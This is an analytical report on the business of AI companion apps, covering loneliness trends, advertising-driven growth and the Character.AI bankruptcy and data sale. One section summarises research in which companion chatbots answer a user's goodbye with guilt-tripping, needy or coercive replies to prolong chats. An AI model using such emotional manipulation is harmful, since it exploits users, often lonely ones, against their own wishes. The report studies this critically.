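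Whether people will pay for relief is less clear, because the trials paid their participants. App store reviews suggest they might. De Freitas and colleagues found that Replika reviews mentioning loneliness averaged 4.7 stars, while the others averaged 4.0. But a happy reviewer may be using the free version. Lonely people also tend to have less money. Roser's *Many people feel lonely, especially in poorer countries* cites a Gallup finding that 32 percent of people who struggle on their income feel lonely, compared with 15 percent of those who live comfortably.

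### Did rising loneliness cause the growth?

The US Surgeon General declared an epidemic of loneliness in 2023, and a common explanation for the growth of companion apps is that more people are lonely. If so, loneliness should have risen at about the same time as spending on the apps, and by enough to help explain it. Gallup's survey data offer a check, because Gallup has repeatedly asked people whether they felt lonely for a lot of the previous day.

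| Date | Lonely adults, US | Lonely adults, worldwide | Quarterly spending on companion apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 25% | – | – |
| October 2022 | 20% | – | – |
| Early 2023 | 17% | 23% (2023) | at most $12.5 million |
| Late 2024 | 20% | – | – |
| 2025 | – | 23% | $115 million (fourth quarter) |
| Early 2026 | – | – | $150 million |

Rising loneliness doesn't fit the timing of the growth in companion apps, because spending on them took off after loneliness had fallen. American loneliness was highest during the pandemic and was down to 17 percent by February 2023, according to Gallup's *Loneliness in U.S. Subsides From Pandemic High*. James and Witters report in *Daily Loneliness Afflicts One in Five in U.S.* that the rate stayed at about 17 or 18 percent for several quarters before reaching 20 percent in late 2024. This later rise may not be the start of a trend, since the rate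 had also been 20 percent in October 2022 and dropped back within four months, according to The Hill's *Number of Americans reporting loneliness continues decline from pandemic peak*.

Gallup's *Over 1 in 5 People Worldwide Feel Lonely a Lot* put the global loneliness rate at 23 percent in 2023, and Roser gives the same figure for 2025.

The rise in loneliness is also too small to explain the growth in spending. An increase from 17 to 20 percent means about 18 percent more lonely people, while spending rose twelvefold between early 2023 and early 2026. Even if every American adult had become lonely, the number of lonely people would have grown less than sixfold.

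Loneliness surged during the pandemic, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* reports that Replika's user base grew by 35 percent. Some of that growth may have come from people having more spare time at home. The effect was noticeable but tiny compared with the growth since 2023.

National averages could hide a rise in loneliness among young adults, who use companions most. International Business Times' *Young Americans Are Twice As Likely To Feel Lonely As Seniors* (2026) reports a NORC survey in which 48 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 were lonely, compared with 24 percent of those 60 and over, but one survey can't show a rise. Any rise would have had to be enormous to account for much of the growth in spending. Gallup's question also doesn't measure how severe loneliness is, so lonely people may have become lonelier without the rate changing.

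A better version of the argument is that many people were already lonely, and language models made the apps good enough for them. The 17 percent of American adults who are lonely number about 44 million, probably more than use companion apps. On this view, loneliness helps explain who uses the apps, and the technology explains why spending grew when it did.

Better relief from loneliness is probably not the main improvement, though. The 15-minute experiment, run in April 2023 with a version of GPT-3, had about as large an effect as De Freitas and colleagues measured with GPT-4 a year later. The participants differed, so the comparison is rough, but a chat seems to have been about as comforting before the boom as during it. Newer models may have improved the apps more in other ways, such as keeping up a long story or a convincing romance.

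### Romance and sex

People will keep wanting love and sex, and the dating industry shows that they will pay for help finding them. According to Appfigures, romantic companion apps earned nearly as much as general ones in the first half of 2026 from about half as many downloads, or about twice as much per download.

This ratio is the clearest sign that people pay for romance in particular, but it has other possible causes. Romantic apps may charge more or put more features behind a paywall, as Replika did when it made erotic role play a paid feature. General apps may attract more teenagers, who have less to spend, or earn more from advertising, which the trackers don't count. Revenue per download also doesn't measure loyalty. An app can earn $20 from someone who subscribes for two months or from someone who pays the same for one week and never returns.

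Romance was also a large part of Replika's appeal before the current boom. De Freitas and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that about half of its users had a romantic relationship with their character. Some of these people were surely lonely, but loneliness doesn't fully explain the demand for romance. Many users of romantic AI have a human partner, and only 5.4 percent of reviews of the app iGirl mentioned loneliness, compared with 19.5 percent for Replika.

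It is harder to judge how well the apps meet this need. Users can become strongly attached, as their grief over the changes to Replika's characters showed. But in Britain, visitors to romantic and sexual companion sites are less likely to return than visitors to broader companion sites.

A developer who keeps making a character more affectionate may put some users off. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people liked a moderately warm AI best and were less attached to the warmest version, which displayed a lot of emotion and claimed to have had personal experiences. The participants had not signed up for a romance, though, so customers of a girlfriend app may tolerate more affection.

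### Taking part in fiction

Users may treat much of the romance on these apps as fiction. Zhang and colleagues found that among people still using Character.AI after a year, 3.6 percent described the chatbots as romantic or intimate partners, about the same share as at the start. Yet about two-thirds of the donated sessions in the team's earlier study contained romantic or intimate role play. The two samples differ, and some people may not want to call a chatbot their partner. But we would expect a gap this wide if most users treat romance as a genre, as readers of romance novels do.

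People took part in stories long before language models existed. Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which players speak and act for their characters, went on sale in 1974. Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site that opened in 2009, holds more than ten million works, many of them about characters from existing books, films and games. Its readers can choose a familiar character and a situation they enjoy. A role-play app offers the same choice and also lets them take part in the scene.

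The reviews that De Freitas and colleagues analysed suggest that some successful apps depend little on loneliness. Only 1.7 percent of Chai's reviews mentioned it, less than a tenth of Replika's share and close to the 1.4 percent for Cleverbot, an old general-purpose chatbot. By early 2026 Chai was one of the category's highest earners. Its reviewers may have been lonely without saying so, and some may have wanted sexual chat rather than a plot. Even so, an app can evidently make money without being known as a cure for loneliness.

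Fiction has an advantage in keeping users coming back. Participants in the British trial gradually found the warm AI less engaging, but a role-play user who tires of one character can start a new story with another. Users who publish their own characters also give others a steady supply of new material, at little cost to the company.

The apps still meet this need imperfectly. A character that forgets the start of a long plot spoils the story, and open conversation leaves the user to think of what happens next. The success of the word games in the Princeton trial suggests that many people are more likely to return for a short task with a clear end. Similarly, Bside's players were more likely to be back a week after an adventure than after a chat.

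The main uncertainty is how willing users are to pay. Archive of Our Own is free and runs on donations, and many fans are used to reading amateur fiction without paying, but mobile game players are used to buying virtual currency and other extras. Role-play apps offer something close to fan fiction but charge for it as games do. Zeta's high earnings show that enough users accept this to support at least some products. General companion apps also earn money from people seeking friendship or romance, so their app-store revenue is only an upper limit on what they earn there from fiction.

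## How much of the growth comes from what the companies do?

Spending on companion apps took off after 2023, which long-standing needs alone can't explain. Some of the growth came from people who already wanted a companion app, and who found and paid for one once the apps became good enough. Companies produced the rest by buying advertisements or making their apps harder to leave. A rough test for separating the two is to ask which growth would continue if a company stopped these efforts. People who hear of an app from friends would keep arriving, but those who come through adverts would not.

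Advertising probably explains many of the sudden rises of individual apps, and cheaper models explain why there are so many apps to choose from. There is little public evidence on how much new features contribute. The tricks some characters use when a user says goodbye do keep users in the conversation longer, but not by enough to account for much growth.

### Cheaper models let small teams in

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to a summary of Epoch AI research (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The research tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

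Companion apps probably save less than this. Prices fall fastest just after a new ability appears, by about 75-fold a year, and two years later they fall only 4.7-fold a year. Companions seem to need only older abilities, since GPT-4 apparently relieved loneliness no better than GPT-3 did. So the slower rate is the better guide to their savings, although none of the five tests measures how well a model stays in character through a long story. At the slower rate, the monthly bill for replies at the invented app in the opening section would fall from $1,100 to about $234 in a year.

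Developers can also spend the savings on a better product. Storychat's top plan lets the model read eight times as much text as the free plan does. Giving every user that much memory would use up the savings from more than a year of falling prices. Free users also add to costs. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that computing still made up 45 percent of Character.AI's costs.

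Open-weight models have done the most to help small teams enter the market. Their makers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model, run it and change how it behaves. A small team can then build an app without paying to train a model or getting permission from a large AI company. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the best models of any kind. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models overall six to seven months behind, but only in cybersecurity skills. A companion app can easily run on a model that far behind, and Character.AI itself has switched to open-weight models.

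The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes how little it now takes to enter the market. Noé Campo built the companion site Seewa AI by himself in three weeks. Minh Luong ran OpenCharacter alone until he sold it, and says it has 100,000 users. Both could choose which AI models to connect, including open ones without safety limits.

Easy entry increases the number of apps much faster than it increases revenue. When Campo spoke to the Bureau, Seewa had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month. A tenth of companion apps earn most of the category's revenue, so hundreds more sites like Seewa would barely change the total. Cheap models may have raised spending indirectly, by letting apps give away more chat and so reach more people who later pay. HereHaven, another small site, offers unlimited free messages and charges for extras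 such as longer replies.

### Memory, voice and images

A company could easily measure the effect of a new feature by giving the feature to a random half of its new users and comparing how many in each half still use the app a month later. Companies rarely publish such results, so outsiders have to rely on academic trials and on cases where an app lost a feature.

In the month-long British trial, giving the AI access to earlier conversations did not make it more engaging. The effect of voice and images is hard to judge by comparing apps with and without them, because the apps with the most features also tend to have the most money for advertising. About a third of the photos that users upload to Seewa are tagged "intimate". Some users clearly want to exchange such pictures, but that doesn't show whether they would leave if they couldn't.

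Removing a feature gives clearer evidence of its effect. Posts about refunds surged after Replika dropped erotic role play, which suggests that some customers had been paying for that feature in particular. Similarly, after Character.AI placed restrictions on teenagers, many people asked for alternatives on Reddit, and developers of smaller apps went there to recruit users. "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," Dennis Colley, HereHaven's developer, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

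Loose content rules are also a product feature, and they cost companies little to provide. Luong says most chats on OpenCharacter were romantic or sexual role play. But a user who moves from Character.AI to HereHaven adds to HereHaven's growth without increasing the total number of companion app users.

The best reason to think product changes mattered is that revenue has grown much faster than the number of users. Adverts mostly bring new users, whereas a better product can persuade existing ones to pay. But tighter limits on free use could also persuade them to pay. Seewa allows ten free messages a day and lets people design a character for free, then asks them to pay when they click "create". "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible," Campo said.

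### What companies spend on advertising

Few companion app companies publish what they spend on finding users. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie and Xingye, is an exception because it is publicly traded. Its selling and distribution costs fell from $87 million in 2024 to $51.9 million in 2025, according to the investor news service Longport. Its revenue grew from $30.5 million to $79 million over the same period, so these costs fell from almost three times revenue to about two-thirds of it.

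MiniMax's audience kept growing through the cut. Its share prospectus gives an average of 19.1 million monthly users in 2024 and 27.6 million in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax reports that paying users rose from about 650,000 to almost 1.8 million over the same periods. Management attributes the growth to word of mouth.

These figures are not strong evidence of lasting demand for Talkie and Xingye, because they also cover MiniMax's other consumer products, such as the video generator Hailuo AI, which may account for much of the growth. Some people who used the apps in 2025 had also probably arrived through the 2024 adverts.

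A ranking by the ad-tracking firm Insightrackr, *April 2026* (Jacky, 2026), estimates where three companion apps advertise.

| App | Main advertising network | Most advertising | Most downloads | Most revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | AdMob (93%) | US, Brazil, Mexico | US, Russia, India | Germany, US, Russia |
| Lovia | Mintegral (71%) | Japan, Germany, US | Mexico, Turkey, Colombia | Mexico, Peru, Colombia |
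| Star Girl | AdMob (93%) | US, Australia, UK | US, Germany, UK | Germany, US, UK |

Google's AdMob and Mintegral place adverts inside other apps, such as free games, so many newcomers probably see a companion app without having looked for one. Other companion apps rely on social media. Linky, which took in $700,000 through the app stores in one month, advertises heavily on Meta's services and invites people to build a girlfriend who looks like "a friend, colleague, or ex", according to Indicator.

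Developers without an advertising budget promote their apps themselves. Luong told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. Campo keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages for promoting Seewa.

### When growth stops with the adverts

Suppose an app spends $2 on advertising for each new user. Most users pay nothing, but on average each one brings in 50 cents a month after store fees and computing costs, so the app needs four months to get its $2 back. It makes $1 per user if users stay for six months and loses 50 cents per user if they stay for three.

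The table shows the app when every user stays exactly six months. The app buys 100,000 new users a month through advertising for eight months and then stops.

| Month | New users | All users | Income | Advertising | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | −$150,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 600,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
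| 8 | 100,000 | 600,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 9 | 0 | 500,000 | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| 12 | 0 | 200,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Growth ends in month 7, while the app is still advertising, because from then on as many people leave each month as arrive. To grow further, the app would have to spend more on adverts each month. When the adverts stop in month 9, the number of users falls at once but profit more than doubles, since the app still earns from users it has already paid to attract. Higher profit can therefore make a company that cuts its advertising look healthy for a few months while it loses users.

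An app whose users stay only three months would have as many users as this one until month 3. It would then stop growing at 300,000 users and lose $50,000 every month.

Now suppose another 50,000 people a month find the six-month app without an advert. After the adverts stop, it settles at 300,000 users instead of none. Those 300,000 are the part of the audience that comes from demand. Outsiders can see this number for a real app only when the company stops advertising long enough for its user count to settle.

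Insightrackr's data on individual apps fit the example fairly well. Lovia's advertising peaked in late March 2026. In April its downloads fell by a third while its revenue more than doubled, as would happen if people who joined in March began to pay in April. BIMOBIMO, an app built around the fantasy of dating a pop idol, had been on sale for more than two years when it sharply increased its advertising in May. Its revenue tripled that month (Insightrackr, 2026), and a month later it ranked second in the category for downloads (Rey, 2026, *June 2026*). The advertising is a much more likely explanation than a sudden change in how many people wanted such an app.

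Insightrackr sells advertising data, so it has an interest in showing that adverts work. A company may also advertise more because an update is already selling well. The revenue estimates are rough too. The top five for April leave out PolyBuzz and Chai, which Sensor Tower had named as the highest earners in early 2026. Still, the ranking shows downloads of several apps rising or falling by about half within a single month, and changes that fast fit shifts in advertising better than shifts in people's need for company.

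### What happens when a user says goodbye

Companies can also raise use by keeping people in the app for longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how six apps reply when a user tries to leave. They held 200 short chats with each app, said goodbye after four exchanges and recorded the reply. Two people then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or hinted at something worth staying for.

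| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4 percent is the average for the first five apps. Flourish is a wellness app, and its result shows that a chatbot can politely let people leave.

These replies are a poor guide to commercial success, since the two top earners, PolyBuzz and Chai, are at opposite ends of the range for the five companion apps. The replies also don't prove that the companies intended them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users write many of the characters on such apps. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will object when the user leaves. The researchers leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions, from training or from something else.

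To measure the effect on users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six randomly assigned replies. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

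| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
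| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that engagement rose up to 14-fold, but the ratio is that large because people who received a neutral reply wrote almost nothing more. The most effective reply added three or four messages and less than a minute and a half to the conversation.

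Participants stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment when the chatbot promised "one more thing", and the promise worked equally well after a 5-minute chat and a 15-minute one. The other replies made people angry, and anger led them to write more without staying longer, probably because they told the chatbot off and left. Among those who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, even when the chatbot had just written that its character was grabbing them by the arm.

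By a rough calculation, this adds little to total use. Nearly a quarter of the real companion users studied said goodbye before leaving. Suppose that a quarter of all sessions end with a goodbye, that 37 percent of those goodbyes meet a manipulative reply, and that each such reply adds 40 seconds, the average effect weighted by how common each tactic was. The average session would then be about four seconds longer. People attached to a character may react more strongly than strangers in an experiment, but even ten times the effect would add well under a minute per session.

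The wish to leave could matter more to a company than the extra seconds. The needy and coercive replies raised that wish by more than 20 points and made people much more inclined to warn others about the app. Participants only imagined using it, so we can't tell from these ratings how many real customers would cancel. The hint at "one more thing" had neither effect. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are poor at noticing this kind of manipulation, though they may turn away from an app if they do. A user who hears the same line every evening would presumably notice eventually, but the researchers tested each person only once.

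Two years before the study, Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Fortune (2023) that Replika did not try to maximise engagement, because it earned its money from subscriptions, and that it nudged people towards human contact. Replika still says on its website that it wants to help users "flourish in real life". Neither statement is a reply to the study, in which almost a third of Replika's answers were manipulative.

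Kuyda's argument makes some commercial sense. Subscribers who chat for longer pay the same but cost more in computing, so a subscription app gains from longer chats only if they make people less likely to cancel. But an app that shows adverts or sells messages earns more when people chat for longer. Luong said of his own trade that "all the incentives are there" to make people spend more time in the app. OpenCharacter's average user spent about 30 minutes a day on it, and the top 1 percent spent three to four hours.

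### If new users became scarce

Growth from advertising would end first. With fewer people left to reach, apps would bid against each other for them, and the price of a new user would rise. In the example above, an increase from $2 to $3 would eliminate the profit on a user who stays six months. Apps whose users leave sooner would have to stop advertising and would lose most of their audience within months.

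Model prices would probably continue to fall, because they depend on the whole AI industry, and companion apps are a tiny part of it. Suppose computing costs 20 cents a month per user in the same example, and that falls by four-fifths. A user who stays six months is then worth $3.96 instead of $3, so the app could afford to advertise again. But its rivals would save just as much and could also bid more for ads, and much of the savings would then go to Google and Meta. Cheaper models would help an app survive with a smaller audience more than they would help it grow.

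Product improvements would still help the companies grow without new users if they gave existing users a reason to stay or pay. They are the most promising source of such growth, but also the one least supported by public evidence. Only the companies' own tests could show which features work.

If users became scarce, companies would be more tempted to design apps that prolong use, since each remaining user would be harder to replace. Messages that bring people back may help a company more than messages that try to stop them leaving. Campo's site automatically emails users who have been silent for several days, with lines such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" He hasn't published how many return. The experiments suggest that if apps responded to the shortage with the needier kind of goodbye, they would lose some of the people they were trying to keep.

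## Why did Character.AI go bankrupt while the category grew?

Character.AI went bankrupt because its users cost more than they brought in. From January to August 2026, the company spent an average of $7 million a month on computing, and its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. It needed outside money to cover the difference, but lawsuits and investigations had deterred almost all potential funders.

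The category could grow despite Character.AI's bankruptcy because the company, though the best-known name, took only a small share of the spending. Its subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in August 2026, when consumers were spending about $90 million a month on companion apps through the app stores. Even if the $2.8 million excludes a 30 percent store fee, the company's share was under 5 percent.

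### From a $1 billion valuation to Chapter 11

Investors led by Andreessen Horowitz put $150 million into Character.AI in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). At the time, the company trained its own language models, which takes far more computing than adapting someone else's. In August 2024, Google took a non-exclusive licence to the technology and hired both founders. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion, much of which went to buying out shareholders rather than running the app.

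Character.AI's audience then appears to have shrunk. Most reports in 2025 gave it about 20 million monthly users, but its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the bankruptcy court in October 2026 that it had about 12 million. The company began restricting under-18s' open-ended chats in October 2025, which may explain part of the fall. But the two figures may be based on different definitions of a monthly user, and Rijo, who covers the case for the advertising news site PPC Land, points out that Adams doesn't say when his figure was measured.

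*Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) cites a footnote in which the company counts 163 million people who use the service or ever have. Only about 7 percent of them still use it in a given month. That fits the heavy early loss of users at other companion apps, although some people have probably opened several accounts.

Character.AI also looked for new income. It introduced advertising in mid-2025, which brought in about $0.5 million that July and $2.5 million in August 2026. Subscription revenue rose from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, partly because the company spent more on marketing. It added in-app purchases in early 2026, but unless it counts them as subscriptions, they can't have earned much, because subscriptions and advertising account for all of the $5.3 million in revenue that August.

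In August 2025, Character.AI hired an investment bank to find a buyer or investor. The bank approached about 28 candidates, according to *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026). The candidates praised the product and its users but thought the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great. The search produced one proposal, which did not lead to a deal.

By September 2026, Disney was one of two parties still negotiating. It had sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter the year before, demanding that it stop using Disney's characters. Now it offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology, and paid $7.5 million of that in advance. Of the 86 people who worked for Character.AI at the end of September, 66 accepted jobs at Disney, according to Rijo (2026). Adams's predecessor as chief executive also joined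 Disney.

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October, a form of bankruptcy that lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises its debts or sells itself. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned users that it would close the platform unless a bidder offered to keep it running.

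Character.AI still had $59.4 million in the bank, enough for about seven months at the rate it was losing money in August. But it also had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

### What it earned and spent

Most of what outsiders know about the company's finances comes from a declaration that Adams filed on 13 October. Rijo gives its revenue figures, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives the costs, which 404 Media took from the same document. Adams is also a senior managing director at Character.AI's chosen financial adviser, and he was arguing for a quick sale. That gave him a reason to stress how bad things were, but he gave the figures under oath.

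| | 2024 | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, monthly average | $13.8 million | $10 million | $7.0 million |
| Computing, whole period | $166 million | $120 million | $56.1 million |
| Subscriptions, single month | $0.6 million (January) | – | $2.8 million (August) |
| Advertising, single month | none | $0.5 million (July) | $2.5 million (August) |

Over these 32 months Character.AI spent about $342 million on computing. If it had earned its peak monthly revenue throughout, it would have taken in $170 million, but for most of the period it earned far less.

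The monthly computing bill halved between 2024 and 2026. Adams credits cheaper graphics processors and the switch from building models to adapting open-weight ones. The smaller audience must have helped too. If it fell from 20 million to 12 million, the monthly computing cost per user rose from about 50 cents in 2025 to 58 cents in 2026. That would be odd, given AMD's report that its hardware halved the cost per token. Perhaps the remaining users chatted more, or the 20 million figure was too high.

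Pay and benefits cost another $19.7 million from January to August. Computing made up 45 percent of all costs. If that share covers the same eight months, costs totaled about $125 million, which leaves about $49 million after computing and pay for everything else, including lawyers, settlements, marketing and store fees. The legal share of this is unclear, and insurers repaid some of the settlements.

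### The cost of one user

The table divides these sums by the number of monthly users to show the company's unit economics. It uses Adams's figure of 12 million and, in case that is too low, the older figure of 20 million.

| Monthly average, January–August 2026 | Total | Per user, if 12 million | Per user, if 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $7.0 million | 58 cents | 35 cents |
| Pay and benefits | $2.5 million | 21 cents | 12 cents |
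| Other costs (derived) | $6.1 million | 51 cents | 31 cents |
| Revenue in the best month | $5.3 million | 44 cents | 27 cents |

Computing cost more than users brought in on either count, even before salaries and legal fees. The comparison favors Character.AI, because it uses average costs but revenue from the best month. But costs had fallen by August. A loss of $8–9 million on revenue of $5.3 million that month implies total costs of about $14 million. If computing was still 45 percent of the total, it cost about $6.2 million, or 52 cents for each of 12 million users.

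Most of the shortfall came from people who paid nothing. If subscribers paid about $10 a month, $2.8 million would come from 280,000 of them, or one user in 43. Each free user brought in about 21 cents from advertising and cost 58 cents in computing, a loss of 37 cents. The money left from a subscriber's $10 after their own computing costs could cover the losses on about 25 free users, but there were 42 for every subscriber.

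People also used the service heavily, averaging about 120 minutes a day per active user, according to Adams. If every active user averaged that much every day, the total would be 720 million hours a month, more than Americans spend on all companion apps in a quarter, so the average probably covers only the days on which people open the app. Computing cost about one cent per hour of use if people used the app every day, and about three cents if the typical user opened it ten days a month. Even at these low rates, the company lost money because users spent so many hours on the app and paid so little.

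### Which explanation fits best?

Heavy use by people on the free tier is the explanation that best fits Character.AI's accounts. The company could have limited free chat, as smaller rivals do, but advertisers pay for time spent in the app, so a limit would have reduced advertising income, its fastest-growing source of revenue.

Advertising income might eventually have covered the company's losses. It grew by about 13 percent a month between July 2025 and August 2026. At that rate, with costs and subscriptions staying at their August level, the company would have broken even in about a year, after losing another $59 million. It had almost exactly that much cash in October, but its creditors had a claim on most of it. New sources of income also rarely keep growing at their early rate, and more adverts might have driven users away.

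The cost of building its own models explains why the company had so little money left, but not why it was still losing money in 2026. By then it was adapting open-weight models, but it still spent more on computing than it earned. If it had spent at the 2026 rate in 2024 and 2025, it would have saved about $117 million, enough to cover 14 more months of losses at the August rate. The actual savings would probably have been smaller, because it also had more users to serve in those years.

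Legal costs increased Character.AI's losses, but the company would have lost money without them. Computing and pay together cost $9.5 million a month, $4.2 million more than the company earned in its best month. Koebler reports that the company described its business as unsustainable even apart from its legal problems.

The lawsuits, several of them from families of teenagers who had harmed themselves or died by suicide, probably did more damage by cutting off funding. A company that loses money can survive for years if investors keep funding it, but almost none of the 28 parties made an offer. The company's advisers had reason to blame the lawsuits rather than the product, and investors who decline a deal often give the politest reason they can. Still, a buyer who feared liability for past chats would have had good reason to stay away in 2025 and bid in a bankruptcy auction, where the court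 can free the buyer from such claims.

The effect of borrowed characters is harder to judge. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) describes the product as a way to chat with AI versions of favourite characters, many of which other companies own. If people came mainly for famous characters, removing them would drive users away, and licensing them would add a cost the company couldn't afford. Disney's letter shows that the risk was real, but we don't know how many users left because a character was removed.

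The loss of staff looks more like a result of the company's trouble than a cause. Adams says many employees quit because they doubted it would survive, and most of the rest went to Disney only weeks before the filing. Google hired the founders much earlier, which may have hurt the product. But it also took away the people most committed to building models from scratch, the company's most expensive activity.

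### The auction and the users' chats

After its collapse, Character.AI had only the app and a licence to its technology left to sell. Disney wanted the licence. On 14 November, Character.AI accepted an opening bid of $10 million for the app from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bid covered the website and apps, the AI models, the brand, nine patents, advertising data, and users' accounts and chats (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*).

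Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. Judge Brendan Shannon approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, the company announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of this is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A second bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app if the deal falls through. Disney won its licence for the original $20 million.

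The two bids together equal about 5 percent of the company's 2023 valuation. The price of the app equals about six months of revenue at the August rate, which is low for a business with 12 million users. But the price is three times the opening bid, and at least one other bidder was willing to buy the app.

The main remaining dispute is about users' chats. In October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data, including that the buyer honour users' existing opt-outs, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026). The standard sale contract that Character.AI filed in November included none of the nine, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

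The contract that Smirks and Pangs later signed has more about privacy, but little of it binds the buyer. In it, Character.AI makes promises about user consent and age checks that lapse when the sale closes. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the deal depends on a court order with three parts:

- the chats can move to the buyer without anyone's further consent;
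- the buyer isn't liable for anything that happened in past chats;
- the court imposes no duties on the buyer that it hasn't accepted.

By late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to block the sale. They say the data includes chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said in a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré that running short of money doesn't release a company from its duty to protect its customers, especially children.

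Character.AI replies that it is not selling data to a data buyer, and that the chats are moving with the platform so that users can keep their characters and histories. It also says that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to Smirks and Pangs. This concession does not fully answer the most serious objection, because the states' figure of 2.1 million counts accounts whose owners declared that they were under 18. The transferred accounts could still include children who claimed to be adults, unless the company's age checks have identified them.

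The company's argument about continuity is a good one for people who still use the app. Many Replika users grieved when their characters changed, and losing a character along with years of conversation could be worse. But the argument doesn't apply to the roughly 150 million people who have used Character.AI but aren't monthly users, most of whom gain nothing if a new owner receives their chats. The court could let current users' histories move automatically and require the company to get former users' permission or delete their data. The buyer would lose little, unless it wants the old chats for training models or targeting adverts.

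Judge Shannon will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month if he approves.

### Do the economics of AI fail?

Koebler, who writes for 404 Media, sees the bankruptcy as one of the first failures in an AI bubble. As Bot Mutiny summarises his reasoning, many AI companies have costs like Character.AI's, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep raising money, while Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising income. On this view, Character.AI failed first because its outside funding ran out.

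Character.AI illustrates a difference between chatbots and earlier consumer apps. A social network spends almost nothing to serve another free user, but a chatbot company pays for computing every time the chatbot replies. An app that attracts devoted users who don't pay can therefore lose more money as it becomes more popular.

Character.AI's accounts alone can't show that AI businesses are bound to lose money, and some rivals report profits from a similar product. Character.AI spent heavily on its own models, started advertising three years after its launch, and earned only 44 cents per user in its best month. A company that spent less on models and started advertising sooner, or that charged a larger share of its users, could make money with the same computing cost per user.

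The auction is a further reason for doubt, because two bidders evidently think someone can run the app at a profit or sell it for more. The winner would take it over without most of the old debts, past legal claims or payroll. But at August's revenue and estimated computing costs, the app would still lose about $0.9 million a month before paying any staff. Cutting the computing bill by 15 percent would eliminate that loss, and such a cut might be possible, since the company halved the same bill in two years. To pay for staff, safety and marketing as well, the new owner would need a much larger cut or users who pay more.

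## How do the profitable apps make money?

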